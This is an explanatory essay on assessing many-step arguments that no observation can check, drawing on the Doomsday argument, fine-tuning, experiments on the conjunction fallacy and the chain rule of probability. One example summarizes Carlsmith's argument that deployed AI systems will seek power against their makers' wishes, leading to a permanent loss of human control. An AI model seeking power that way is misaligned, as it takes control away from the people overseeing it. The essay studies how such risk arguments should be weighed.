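# Judging long speculative arguments that no observation can check

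## What is a long argument that no observation can check?

Some arguments reach a large conclusion through many steps, and nobody can check the conclusion by observation. Philosophers argue this way about the existence of God, cosmologists about universes beyond the reach of any telescope, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) about events that may be decades away. Anyone judging such an argument has little to go on except what it assumes, how its steps connect, and how much doubt builds up across them. Three examples have serious defenders and stubborn critics.

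The Doomsday argument concerns how long humanity will last. In *The end is nigh* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie reasoned that if humanity dies out soon, people alive today hold an ordinary place in its history, since about one in ten of all the humans who ever lived are alive now. If humanity goes on to fill the galaxy, they belong to a tiny early minority. Leslie argued that we should hesitate to think ourselves so exceptional, and should therefore take the danger of an early end more seriously than we did. The argument led him to raise his estimate of the chance of extinction within five centuries from about 5% to 40%.

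The argument from cosmic fine-tuning starts from a view many physicists hold, that the universe can support life only because its laws, some of its constants and its early conditions fall within narrow limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "fine-tuning" in this sense, without presupposing a tuner. Defenders of design conclude that there is one. In a comparison reported in The Philosophers' Magazine, they argue that a radio dial resting exactly on a station did not get there by a fluke. Others who defend an inference from fine-tuning instead propose a vast number of universes with differing constants, of which only a few permit life and contain observers.

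The third argument is that AI systems will seize power. Joseph Carlsmith (2021) set it out in six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Under these premises, people will become able to build systems that make plans and understand how power would help them, and will have strong reasons to use them. Systems that never seek power against their makers' wishes will be much harder to build than systems that merely look attractive to deploy. Some deployed systems will therefore seek power against those wishes, and humanity will permanently lose control.

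### The parts of an argument

For a smaller example, suppose Anna has to reach a wedding on an island by noon. She reasons that her train will run on time, that if it does, she will catch the ferry, and that if she catches the ferry, she will be at the wedding by noon. She concludes that she will be there by noon.

The three statements before "therefore" are premises, claims that an argument takes as given in order to reach its conclusion. Anna's argument is valid, which means that its conclusion must be true if all its premises are true. An argument can be valid even if its premises are absurd. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are items made of gold, and all items made of gold are time-travel devices, so all toasters are time-travel devices. Logicians call a valid argument "sound" only if its premises are in fact true, so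 testing for soundness means checking both the form and the premises.

An argument can fail both tests and still have a true conclusion. Anna's train may run late, but a cousin with a motorboat may get her to the church anyway. Finding a flaw in an argument therefore removes one reason to believe its conclusion but doesn't show that the conclusion is false. People easily forget this when they dislike the conclusion.

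Anna is not certain of her premises, of course. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1; someone who is 80% confident, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* puts it, has a credence of 0.8. Say that Anna's credence in a punctual train is 0.9. For the ferry she needs a conditional probability, the probability of one claim on the supposition that another is true. Supposing that the train is on time, she gives herself 0.8 for catching the boat. (Without that supposition the figure would be lower, because a late train might make her miss it.) Supposing that she catches the train and the boat as planned, she puts her chance of arriving by noon at 0.9. The probability that the whole plan works is then

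P(train) × P(ferry | train) × P(noon | train, ferry) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65,

where the upright bar means "supposing that". The same rule governs plain proportions. The share of the world's people born in Sydney, to take an illustration from Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, equals the share born in Australia times the share of Australians born in Sydney. Anna's 0.65 covers only the route she planned. Any chance of a rescue by motorboat comes on top of it.

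### What feedback does elsewhere

By noon Anna will know whether she was right. If she makes the trip every month, she will also learn whether she is too hopeful about ferries, and she can correct herself without studying the structure of her reasoning. Most fields rely heavily on this kind of correction. An engineer can see whether a bridge stands. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days can count how many were wet. A mathematical proof has no outcome to wait for, but another mathematician or a computer program can check it line by line under rules that everyone accepts.

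Even a very abstract theory can be tested this way. Einstein's general theory of relativity implied that the Sun bends light passing near it. Arthur Eddington organized two expeditions to look for this effect during the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919, and they found it. Physicists had not expected the result, which made it stronger evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more surprising a successful prediction is, the more it should raise confidence in the theory behind it. A physicist who could not follow Einstein's derivation still had a good reason to trust its conclusion.

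No available observation can settle arguments about God or doomsday. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question "conceptual" if nobody has an accessible right answer or a widely accepted method of finding one, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. They contrast such questions with coding and mathematics, where feedback is verifiable. Their working assumption is that people can judge an argument more easily than its conclusion, at least when they see it next to the arguments it answers. As evidence, they note that philosophers have settled few of their great debates, yet both sides often agree on which arguments are important. This agreement gives the assumption some support, but two people can agree that an argument is important and still disagree about whether it is sound.

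The Doomsday argument is one example. The cosmologist Brandon Carter thought of it in the 1980s. Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, lists distinguished philosophers and physicists among its supporters and reports that most people who hear it think at first that something must be wrong with it. He thinks it fails too, though not for the popular reasons. In October 2026, Brewer and colleagues worked through the probabilities again and supported a mild form of the argument, in which a person's place in the order of human births counts somewhat against a very large human future. Four decades of debate have made the positions more precise, but no observation has decided between them.

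### Never, not yet, and in part

"No observation can check it" covers several different situations. In the 1930s the British philosopher A. J. Ayer made a distinction that helps to separate them, and the lecture notes *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* (2004) quote his example. Ayer could not find out whether there were mountains on the far side of the moon, because no rocket existed that could take him there, but he knew what observation would settle the matter. He contrasted this with a sentence about "the Absolute", a supposed ultimate reality that enters into evolution and progress but is itself capable of neither. He could not conceive of any observation that would help to check that sentence. The first pictures of the moon's far side came in October 1959 from the Luna 3 spacecraft, and NASA's *First Photo of the Lunar Far Side* (2025) describes them as noisy and indistinct.

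Ayer went further and declared untestable sentences meaningless. One can keep his distinction without accepting that claim, which is useful because his attempts to define testability precisely ran into trouble. Isaiah Berlin's objection, which the *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* notes also describe, is relevant when someone says that a speculative argument makes predictions. The claim that the Absolute is lazy, combined with the premise that if the Absolute is lazy then this object is red, predicts that the object is red. But seeing that it is red would teach us nothing about the Absolute. A prediction tests a claim only if there is some independent reason to accept the premise that links them.

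Some arguments can never be tested, because no observation that anyone can describe would settle the conclusion. The inference to a designer comes close, and so does the inference to other universes if they have no causal contact with ours.

Other arguments cannot be tested yet. Carlsmith framed his premises as claims about what will happen by 2070 to remind himself that he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see them confirmed or falsified. Setting such a date imposes some discipline on an author, but it is less help to a reader who has to decide what to do in the meantime. In this case, confirming the argument would mean observing the catastrophe itself.

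Some arguments have steps that can be tested. Physicists can calculate what would happen to stars and atoms if a constant had a different value, though no such calculation bears on the further step from a narrow range to a designer. Evidence also comes in every month on whether companies have strong incentives to build AI systems that plan and act, since that question concerns the present as well as the future. An argument loses its support if a tested step fails, but a step that passes leaves the untested ones as doubtful as they were. A reader who watches the early premises come true may feel that the whole argument is doing well, even though the evidence does not bear on the premise that causes most of the disagreement.

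A single argument can belong under more than one of these headings. The total number of humans who will ever live is a fact about the future that observation could eventually settle. But the Doomsday argument also needs a rule that tells each person to think of herself as a typical human, and no census could confirm a rule about how to reason. Its conclusion is also hard to refute because Leslie, as Bostrom notes, claims only that an early end is more probable than we thought. If humanity flourishes for another million years, he can fairly reply that the less likely outcome occurred.

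### Descartes on long deductions

The worry that length itself makes an argument dangerous goes back at least to René Descartes's *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, probably written in the 1620s. Descartes accepted two routes to certain knowledge, intuition and deduction. He used "intuition" to mean seeing at a glance that something must be so, as anyone can see that a triangle has just three sides. Deduction moves from one intuition to the next. He compared a long deduction to a chain. We cannot see all the links at once, but we know that the last connects with the first because we have gone along them one at a time and remember that each was attached to its neighbor. Deduction therefore differs from intuition in "borrowing its certainty from memory", as Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach translated it in 1954, and he thought memory was weak.

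He saw two ways for this to go wrong. Sometimes the series of inferences is so long that a person who reaches the end no longer remembers the steps that led there. Sometimes people hurry and skip intermediate conclusions without noticing. In either case "the least oversight immediately breaks the chain", and the conclusion loses all its certainty.

Descartes' remedy was to review the argument repeatedly. Suppose that I have worked out how a magnitude A relates to B, B to C, C to D, and D to E. I cannot work out how A relates to E unless I remember all four relations. So I should run through them again and again, holding each in view while I pass to the next, until I move from first to last so quickly that I leave hardly anything to memory and seem to see the whole at once. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Method* (2020) observes that as the series grows, a reasoner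 will eventually lose track of some of the inferences, however many times he goes over them.

The advice helps with forgetting and haste, but it does less for a reader of the three arguments above. Someone who accepts a false premise on the first reading will probably accept it on the tenth, when it has also become familiar. And Descartes was writing about arguments in which every step is certain. He rejected merely probable knowledge, and he complained that philosophers made conjectures, grew confident in them over time and eventually confused them with evident truths. In an argument about the far future or the origin of the constants, hardly any step is certain. A person can remember every step of such an argument, find no gap, and still believe the conclusion much more firmly than the steps justify.

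### Two checks on structure

A premise audit is one of two checks for errors that rereading misses. It involves listing every claim an argument needs and testing each separately. This should catch false premises, unstated premises, and premises that mean more than they seemed to.

One of the examples Cooper and colleagues give is of the last kind. Many philosophers deny that anyone can derive a claim about what ought to happen from purely factual premises, but one might try to do so with this argument: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The argument is valid, and both premises seem purely factual. The first contains the word "ought", but it only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes and could be true even if nobody had any obligations. The second, however, has to imply, among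 other things, a bold moral claim for the argument to work, namely that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. A reader can find this claim by asking what each line has to mean, but not by going over the three lines faster and faster, as Descartes advised.

Probability propagation means using the rules of probability to carry the uncertainty in each premise through to the conclusion. It should reveal misplaced confidence, especially the mistake of treating a conclusion as about as likely as the steps that lead to it. Each of Anna's three steps had a probability of at least 0.8, and if asked on the platform she might well have called her arrival "80 or 90% likely", but the probability of the whole plan was 0.65.

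Carlsmith applied both checks to his own argument. He wrote out six premises, each assuming the earlier ones were true, and gave each a credence. He said he cared less about the final number than about making the argument easier to debate, and he warned that he was assigning subjective probabilities to imprecisely defined claims. The checks also depend on each other. If Anna never asks whether the ferry runs on Saturdays, her 0.8 for catching it doesn't account for that doubt, and the final probability will include the same mistake with no sign that anything is missing.

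## What do people get wrong when they judge many-step arguments by feel?

Anna could have calculated her 0.65 on the back of her ticket, but few people do this kind of calculation for an argument they read. Instead, they form an impression of the whole. Psychologists have studied these impressions since the 1950s, mostly with marbles, dice and short stories, which let an experimenter calculate the right answer or at least detect when people contradict themselves.

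### Chains of chance events

Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1971), in *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice*, simulated a task in which a person succeeds only by choosing correctly at each of several stages. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, and people tend to overestimate it. Cohen and colleagues noted that in earlier experiments many people seemed to add the chances instead of multiplying them, which would make success look more likely with every extra stage.

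In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between gambles. One choice was between drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red and drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble after each draw. Most people preferred the seven draws, although the chance of winning that way is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. In another choice, most people preferred the single draw, with its 0.50 chance, to drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which has a chance of about 0.52. Bar-Hillel attributed both mistakes to people keeping their estimate for a compound event too close to the probability of its parts. They therefore overestimate the chance that all of several events will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will.

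Choices between such closely matched gambles don't show how large the error is, but Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) measured it in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*. They had 29 students in Basel watch marbles come out of five boxes, each with its own proportion of solid and striped marbles, and then estimate the chance of drawing a particular pair from two of the boxes. The estimates were too high by 0.18 on average. After a second round of watching, the students were better at ranking the pairs by probability, but their estimates were still too high by 0.17. In about half of these judgments, they rated a pair as more probable than one of the two draws that made it up, although a pair can't be more probable than either of its draws.

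Most of the students seemed to be averaging the two probabilities. If one draw has a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.8, the probability of both is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. A weighted average that puts four-fifths of the weight on the less likely draw gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56. For most students, a formula of this kind predicted their estimates better than multiplication did.

The average of several probabilities is never below the lowest of them. Ten steps with a probability of 0.9 each average 0.9, but if they are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.35. Nilsson and colleagues tested pairs, so it is a guess that people also average over ten steps. If they do, that would explain why a reader who finds each step of a long argument convincing can feel just as convinced by the conclusion.

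### Details that make a story more convincing

In the best-known experiment on this subject, Tversky and Kahneman (1983, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*) described a fictional woman called Linda. She was 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable than the first. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and thought people made it because they were judging how well each description fit Linda.

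Psychologists have argued about whether the students misread the question. They may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case their answer was reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman anticipated this and asked 119 other students to rate each statement on a nine-point scale, which gives less reason to treat the two as rivals. Even so, 82% rated the longer one higher. The figure fell to 57% when they reworded the shorter statement to cover both feminist and non-feminist bank tellers, and it was 56% when they asked students which statement they would bet on for $10. Misreading may explain some of the original 85%, but a majority still made the mistake when the experimenters tried to rule out misreading.

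Other critics point out that "probable" in ordinary conversation can mean something like "plausible", and that a listener naturally assumes the details about Linda were mentioned for a reason. They can cite evidence that errors become much rarer when people are asked for counts. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure was higher in 65% of cases. When they asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% of students made the error. But the question about percentages did not contain the word "probable", so ambiguity in that word cannot explain all the errors.

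An experiment with professional forecasters is less open to this dispute and closer to a speculative argument. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations in that year. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Nobody saw both versions, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to exclude an invasion. Adding an event cannot raise the probability, but the average estimate was more than three times as high with the invasion included.

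People seem to find a longer statement more probable when the added detail explains the outcome. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether it was more probable that a randomly chosen Mr. F. had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The longer statement was chosen by 58%, but by only 29% when the age belonged to an unrelated Mr. G. This is a problem for anyone reading a long argument, because a good author makes each step a reason to expect the next. Doing so sometimes raises the conditional probability of the later step, but it also makes the whole sequence feel more likely than some of its parts, which is never true.

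Tversky and Kahneman warned that they had designed their problems to bring out the error, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often people make it in ordinary life. When they described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone answered correctly.

### Treating a best guess as a fact

In many arguments, the conclusion of one step becomes the evidence for the next. Psychologists call this multistage inference, and it interested the US Army because intelligence analysts do it all the time. *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis* (Johnson and Halpin, 1974) reports an experiment in which 18 enlisted men worked through 24 problems about identifying an enemy division. In some problems they learned a battalion's type and had to infer the type of its division, while in others they learned only a company's type and had to infer the battalion's type first. The experimenters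 supplied the probabilities that linked the levels. The more stages there were between the evidence and the conclusion, the more the men's estimates exceeded the correct ones, because they didn't appreciate how much each stage weakens the evidence.

One proposed explanation, from *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973), is that people pick the most likely result of one stage and then reason at the next as if it were certain. An analyst who is 70% sure that a company belongs to an armored battalion carries on as though it did, ignoring the 30% chance that it doesn't.

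Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, found a very similar habit among 300 people in the United States. Participants saw two "robots", each with its own way of filling bags A and B with purple and orange balls. A computer picked one robot at random to fill the bags, then drew a ball from a random bag. Participants saw the ball but did not know which robot or bag the computer had picked, and they had to estimate the chance that the ball came from bag A.

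In one of the tasks, the first robot put six purple balls in bag A and one in bag B, and the second robot put one in A and two in B. Each bag held six balls. Suppose that the ball is purple. Seven of the ten purple balls belong to the first robot's arrangement, so there is a 70% chance that the first robot filled the bags. If it did, the chance of bag A is 6/7, or about 86%. If the second robot did, the chance is 1/3. The right answer gives each possibility its proper weight:

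0.7 × 6/7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7.

Someone who treats the likelier robot as certain will answer 86% instead. The screen displayed both the 86% and the 33%, so participants only had to combine them.

About a third of all answers in the experiment gave full weight to the robot that better fitted the ball, and another 12% gave full weight to the other robot. In 18%, people averaged the two figures. Only 8% came within two percentage points of the right answer. In a follow-up, Aina and Schneider added a third robot whose prediction was the correct answer, and relying on the best-fitting robot was still the most common response. The mistakes partly canceled out, so the average answer was only about five points off. Averaging can help someone who polls a crowd, but not someone reading an argument alone. If she treats a 70% guess as a fact at every step, she will reach the end unaware of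 the doubt she should have carried forward.

People are sometimes too cautious in tasks of this kind, however. In another experiment that Johnson and Halpin describe, 21 people each judged 60 reports from sources of known reliability. They mostly drew weaker conclusions than the reports justified. But their confidence fell too slowly as the sources became less reliable, and it was generally too high for the least reliable ones. Arguments about the distant future or the origin of physical constants are more like the unreliable sources than the reliable ones, so I expect people to be overconfident about them, though the experiment can't establish this.

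### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Besides misjudging probabilities, people misjudge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. For example, many readers will accept this argument because its conclusion is obviously true: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. But the argument is invalid, because the premises could be true even if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things in the world.

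Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, gave students arguments of this sort and asked them to judge only whether the conclusion followed from the premises. Across three experiments, the students accepted these shares of the arguments:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
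| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Students accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones, whether or not the conclusion was believable. But they accepted more invalid arguments with believable conclusions than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Psychologists call this belief bias. They still disagree about its cause, including whether a believable conclusion makes people reason worse or just makes them readier to answer "valid".

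It's often sensible to let an absurd conclusion count against an argument. If the argument is valid, at least one premise must be false, and a reader may reasonably look for it. The students' mistake was to let the absurdity affect their judgment of the logic. Belief bias can therefore help or hurt a speculative argument, depending on what the reader already believes. Someone who already expects AI to end badly may overlook a gap in an argument for that conclusion, and someone who finds the idea ridiculous may see a gap where there is none.

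### How taking a claim apart can mislead

The way a person divides a claim into pieces affects how likely they judge it to be, so judging each piece separately may not avoid these errors. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked Stanford undergraduates to estimate the probabilities of different causes of death for a person chosen at random from those who die in the United States each year. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave an average of 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately. These categories cover the same deaths, but the students' average estimates of 22%, 18% and 33% add up to 73%. Tversky and Koehler called this unpacking, and argued that naming a possibility reminds people of it or makes it more vivid.

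An author can therefore make a catastrophe seem more likely by listing many ways it might happen, and a critic can make the argument seem more likely to fail by listing many places where it might go wrong.

The marble experiment by Nilsson and colleagues suggests that people who score a chain one stage at a time may underrate it when each stage is very likely. Two of the five boxes held 95% solid marbles. The students had watched samples with that same proportion, but on average they put the chance of drawing a solid marble at 0.83 for one box and 0.82 for the other. (They rated unlikely draws too high.) If an argument has six independent steps, each with a probability of 0.95, the probability that all six hold is about 0.74. A judge who scores each step at 0.83 and multiplies correctly gets 0.33.

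The same students overrated pairs of draws when they judged them by feel, but underrated the likely individual draws whose probabilities a careful person would have multiplied to get the answer. This matters for the alleged "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a critic makes a claim look unlikely by splitting it into many stages and multiplying probabilities that are all too low. The marble data show that multiplication can replace an answer that is much too high with one that is much too low, but they don't prove that critics of real arguments make this mistake.

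### Whether expertise helps

Knowing the subject did little to prevent errors in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. They asked 103 internal medicine physicians to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. On average across five such problems, 91% of the physicians ranked the combination of a typical and an atypical symptom above the atypical symptom alone. When asked whether they had taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one, 60 out of 62 said no.

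Training in statistics had a more mixed effect. When Linda's two descriptions were part of a list of eight, 85% of doctoral students in decision science got the order wrong, against 89% of undergraduates with no background in statistics. When 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses saw the two statements together, only 36% made the mistake, compared with 82% of untrained students. Trained people seem to know the rule and apply it if they notice that it is relevant. They seldom get that chance with an argument spread over fifty pages, because the whole chain and a single link never appear side by side. Individual habits of thought may also matter. Huang and Busemeyer analyzed a large set of probability judgments and found fewer fallacies among people with high scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong.

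Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of presentation affected professional philosophers' verdicts on moral puzzles, such as whether one may kill one person to save five. The effect was about as large as it was for other academics and people outside universities. The order also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterward. In a 2015 follow-up by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, the effect was no smaller among participants who were made to pause and think about different versions of the case before answering, or among those who claimed expertise on the question. Both studies used short cases rather than long chains of reasoning, but it would be rash to assume that the order of sections in a long paper has no similar influence on specialists.

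Simple aids reduced errors more than expertise did. When Tversky and Kahneman asked for the percentage of men over 55 before asking about men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack, errors fell from 65% to 31%. When the questions also used counts out of 100, errors fell to 11%. In a second experiment by Nilsson and colleagues, students who had a memory aid for the probabilities of single draws overestimated the probabilities of pairs less. These results support writing down an argument's parts, provided the numbers assigned to them are reasonable.

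### From marbles to speculative arguments

All of these experiments used short laboratory tasks, and participants never judged a long speculative argument. They had minutes, sometimes seconds, and usually little reason to care. Someone who reads Leslie on doomsday or Carlsmith on AI can take weeks over it, reread doubtful pages and look up what critics have written. The experimenters knew when an estimate was 0.18 too high because they had filled the boxes themselves, but nobody knows the true probability that AI systems will seek power, so nobody can measure the error in a reader's estimate. The experiments give good reason to distrust an overall impression, but we can't use them to predict the size of the error in a particular case, or even its direction.

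The conjunction fallacy is an exception, because a reader can detect it without knowing the right answer. If someone puts the chance that all six of Carlsmith's premises are true at 10%, and on another day puts the chance that the third is true at 8%, she has made a mistake, whatever happens later. Any reader can test herself by writing down how likely the whole argument is to hold and later, without looking at that number, how likely each premise is to be true. She should ask about the argument and not its conclusion, which might be true for some other reason. If the first number is higher than any one of the others, she has to change at least one of her estimates, though the test doesn't show which.

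## How does doubt about the premises add up?

Even if estimates pass this test, the confidence they justify in the conclusion still depends on how the premises relate to one another and on whether the conclusion could be true without them.

### The chain rule

A conditional probability is a proportion. P(B | A) is the probability that A and B are both true, divided by the probability that A is true. Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). To bring in a third claim, treat "A and B" as one claim and apply the rule again. Repeating this for any number of claims gives the chain rule:

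P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁).

Anna used it with three claims, and her total doubt is the sum of the chances that the plan fails at each one. The chance that it fails at the train is 0.1. The chance that the train is punctual but she misses the ferry is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the chance that she catches both and still arrives late is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072. These add up to 0.352, which is 1 minus the 0.648 chance that the plan works.

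Claims are independent if the truth of some doesn't change the probability of the others. The probability that independent claims are all true is the product of their separate probabilities. If five independent premises each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

### When nobody knows how the premises are connected

A reader can often estimate the probability of each premise without knowing how the premises depend on one another. Suppose again that there are five premises, each with a probability of 0.9, and picture 100 equally likely possibilities. Each premise is false in ten of them. If the five sets of ten don't overlap, at least one premise is false in 50 possibilities, and all five are true in the other 50. If every premise is false in the same ten possibilities, all five are true in the other 90. The probability that all the premises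 are true can therefore be anything from 0.5 to 0.9. It is 0.59 if the premises are independent.

Premises that rest on the same disputed theory tend to fail together, which pushes the figure up toward 0.9. For premises that fail separately, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga gives an example in *Why Necessary?*, a section of his book *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000). Before someone rolls a die, it probably won't land on one, it probably won't land on two, and so on up to six. Each of these claims has a probability of 5/6, but they can't all be true. Multiplying the six probabilities as if the claims were independent gives 0.33, when the probability that all six are true is zero.

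The American philosopher Ernest Adams showed that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is never greater than the sum of the uncertainties of its premises, where a claim's uncertainty is 1 minus its probability. This holds however the premises are connected. If the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false, so the chance that the conclusion is false can't exceed the chance that at least one premise is false. That chance can't exceed the sum of the premises' separate chances of being false, because the sum counts any case with several false premises more than once.

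If five premises each have a probability of 0.9, their uncertainties add up to 0.5, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.5. With ten such premises, the uncertainties add up to 1, and the conclusion is no longer guaranteed any probability above zero. A guarantee of at least 0.9 for the conclusion would require a probability of 0.98 for each of five premises, or 0.995 for each of twenty. Premises that the argument can do without don't count toward the sum. The result also assumes that the argument is valid, so any chance of a mistake in the reasoning adds further doubt.

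### When a premise fails but the conclusion is true

The probability that all the premises are true is not yet the probability of the conclusion. If C is the conclusion and "all" means that every premise is true, then

P(C) = P(C | all) × P(all) + P(C | not all) × P(not all).

In a valid argument P(C | all) is 1, so the first term is P(all). The second term is the probability that the conclusion is true even though at least one premise is false. Suppose Anna thinks that if her plan breaks down, there is a 25% chance her cousin will fetch her in the motorboat in time. Her probability of reaching the wedding by noon is then 0.648 + 0.352 × 0.25, or about 0.74. For the five independent premises, the conclusion has a probability of 0.59 if it can't be true when any premise is false, 0.71 if it has a 30% chance in that case, and 0.92 if it has an 80% chance.

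A reader who estimates P(C | not all), the probability that the conclusion is true if at least one premise is false, shouldn't just use the probability she gave the conclusion before she met the argument. Learning that a premise is false may itself make the conclusion less likely, just as learning that a train is late makes it less likely that a passenger will arrive on time.

The biblical scholar Robert Stein criticized attempts to reconstruct the history of Q, a lost source that many scholars think was used in writing the gospels of Matthew and Luke. In a calculation that Secular Frontier's *In Defense of Dwindling Probability* quotes with approval, he gave the first five hypotheses in such a reconstruction probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, multiplied them, and concluded that the fifth had a probability of a little more than 8%. But 8% is the probability that all five are true,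 and it is the probability of the fifth only if the fifth can't be true unless the other four are. Stein seems to have overlooked the possibility that the fifth is true even though another is false. If the fifth had a 30% chance of being true when at least one of the other four was false, its probability would be 0.086 + 0.784 × 0.3, or about 32%.

### Chains and cables

Descartes compared a long deduction to a chain. In an 1868 essay attacking Descartes, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote that philosophers should reason in cables instead. A chain is no stronger than its weakest link, but a cable's fibers can be very slender as long as there are enough of them and they are closely connected. When premises are uncertain, a chain can be even weaker than its weakest link. If an argument needs five premises and each has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all five are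 true can be much lower than 0.9.

Secular Frontier illustrates the cable with a wet lawn. There is an 80% chance of rain this afternoon, and if it rains, a 90% chance that the lawn will be wet this evening, so this route has a probability of 72%. A sprinkler on a timer has a 90% chance of coming on and a 90% chance of soaking the lawn if it does, which gives 81%. If the two routes are independent, the chance that both fail and the lawn stays dry is 0.28 × 0.19, or about 5%. The lawn is therefore about 95% likely to be wet, although neither route alone made it more than 81% likely. If the sprinkler switches itself off when it rains, the probability falls to 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.81, or about 88%.

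Evidence can form a cable too. By Bayes's theorem, the odds on a claim after new evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a claim has a probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the probability only to 0.25. Five such pieces, if independent, multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243 and raise the probability to 0.96. If someone discredits one of the five, the probability is still 0.9, whereas a chain of premises no longer supports its conclusion once one premise is discredited.

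Independence matters even more here than in a chain. If the five pieces of evidence turn out to be five newspapers copying one report, they count as one, and the probability is 0.25 again. Peirce's fibers have to connect by supporting the same conclusion, but they mustn't share a source of error.

### Plantinga's dwindling probabilities

One dispute among philosophers of religion turned on nearly all of these points. In *Revelation* (1992), Richard Swinburne had argued that evidence available to anyone, believer or not, supports the central doctrines of Christianity. Plantinga is a Christian as well, but he held that belief in those doctrines needs the help of the Holy Spirit. In *Why Necessary?* he tried to show that the historical route could not replace it. He divided an argument like Swinburne's into six steps, each assuming the ones before it, and gave them probabilities he considered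 generous:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| God exists | at least 0.9 |
| God would make some kind of revelation to humankind | 0.9 to 1 |
| Jesus's teachings can sensibly be extended to the central doctrines | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Jesus rose from the dead | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| In raising him, God endorsed his teachings | 0.9 |
| The extension of his teachings to the doctrines is true | 0.7 to 0.9 |

Multiplying the low ends of Plantinga's ranges gives 0.21, and by his calculation the midpoints give 0.35. He called it ludicrous to attach exact numbers to such claims, but thought that vague estimates should roughly obey the rules of probability. He concluded that if background knowledge were all we had, "the only sensible course would be agnosticism."

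Plantinga called the problem the principle of dwindling probabilities. Someone who has argued that God probably exists can't treat "God exists" as a known fact in the next step. She has to multiply the probability that God exists by the probability of the next step given that God exists. Plantinga was right about this, and the mistake he described is the best-guess habit that Gettys and colleagues proposed.

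Plantinga's formula shows that the probability of the doctrines is "at least" 0.35. It gives only a minimum because it leaves out the second term in the equation for P(C), as he explained in a note. He had illustrated this with guests at a party. If Paul is probably there, and Eleonore probably comes when Paul does, then Eleonore is probably there, but she might also come without him. A minimum of 0.35 is compatible with a true value of 0.9, so it can't by itself make agnosticism the only sensible course. Plantinga (2001) was more careful in *Rationality and public evidence*, where he wrote that such arguments don't show that Christian belief is more probable than not. That is a claim about the arguments, and it does follow if his estimates are right.

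### Other routes and parallel cases

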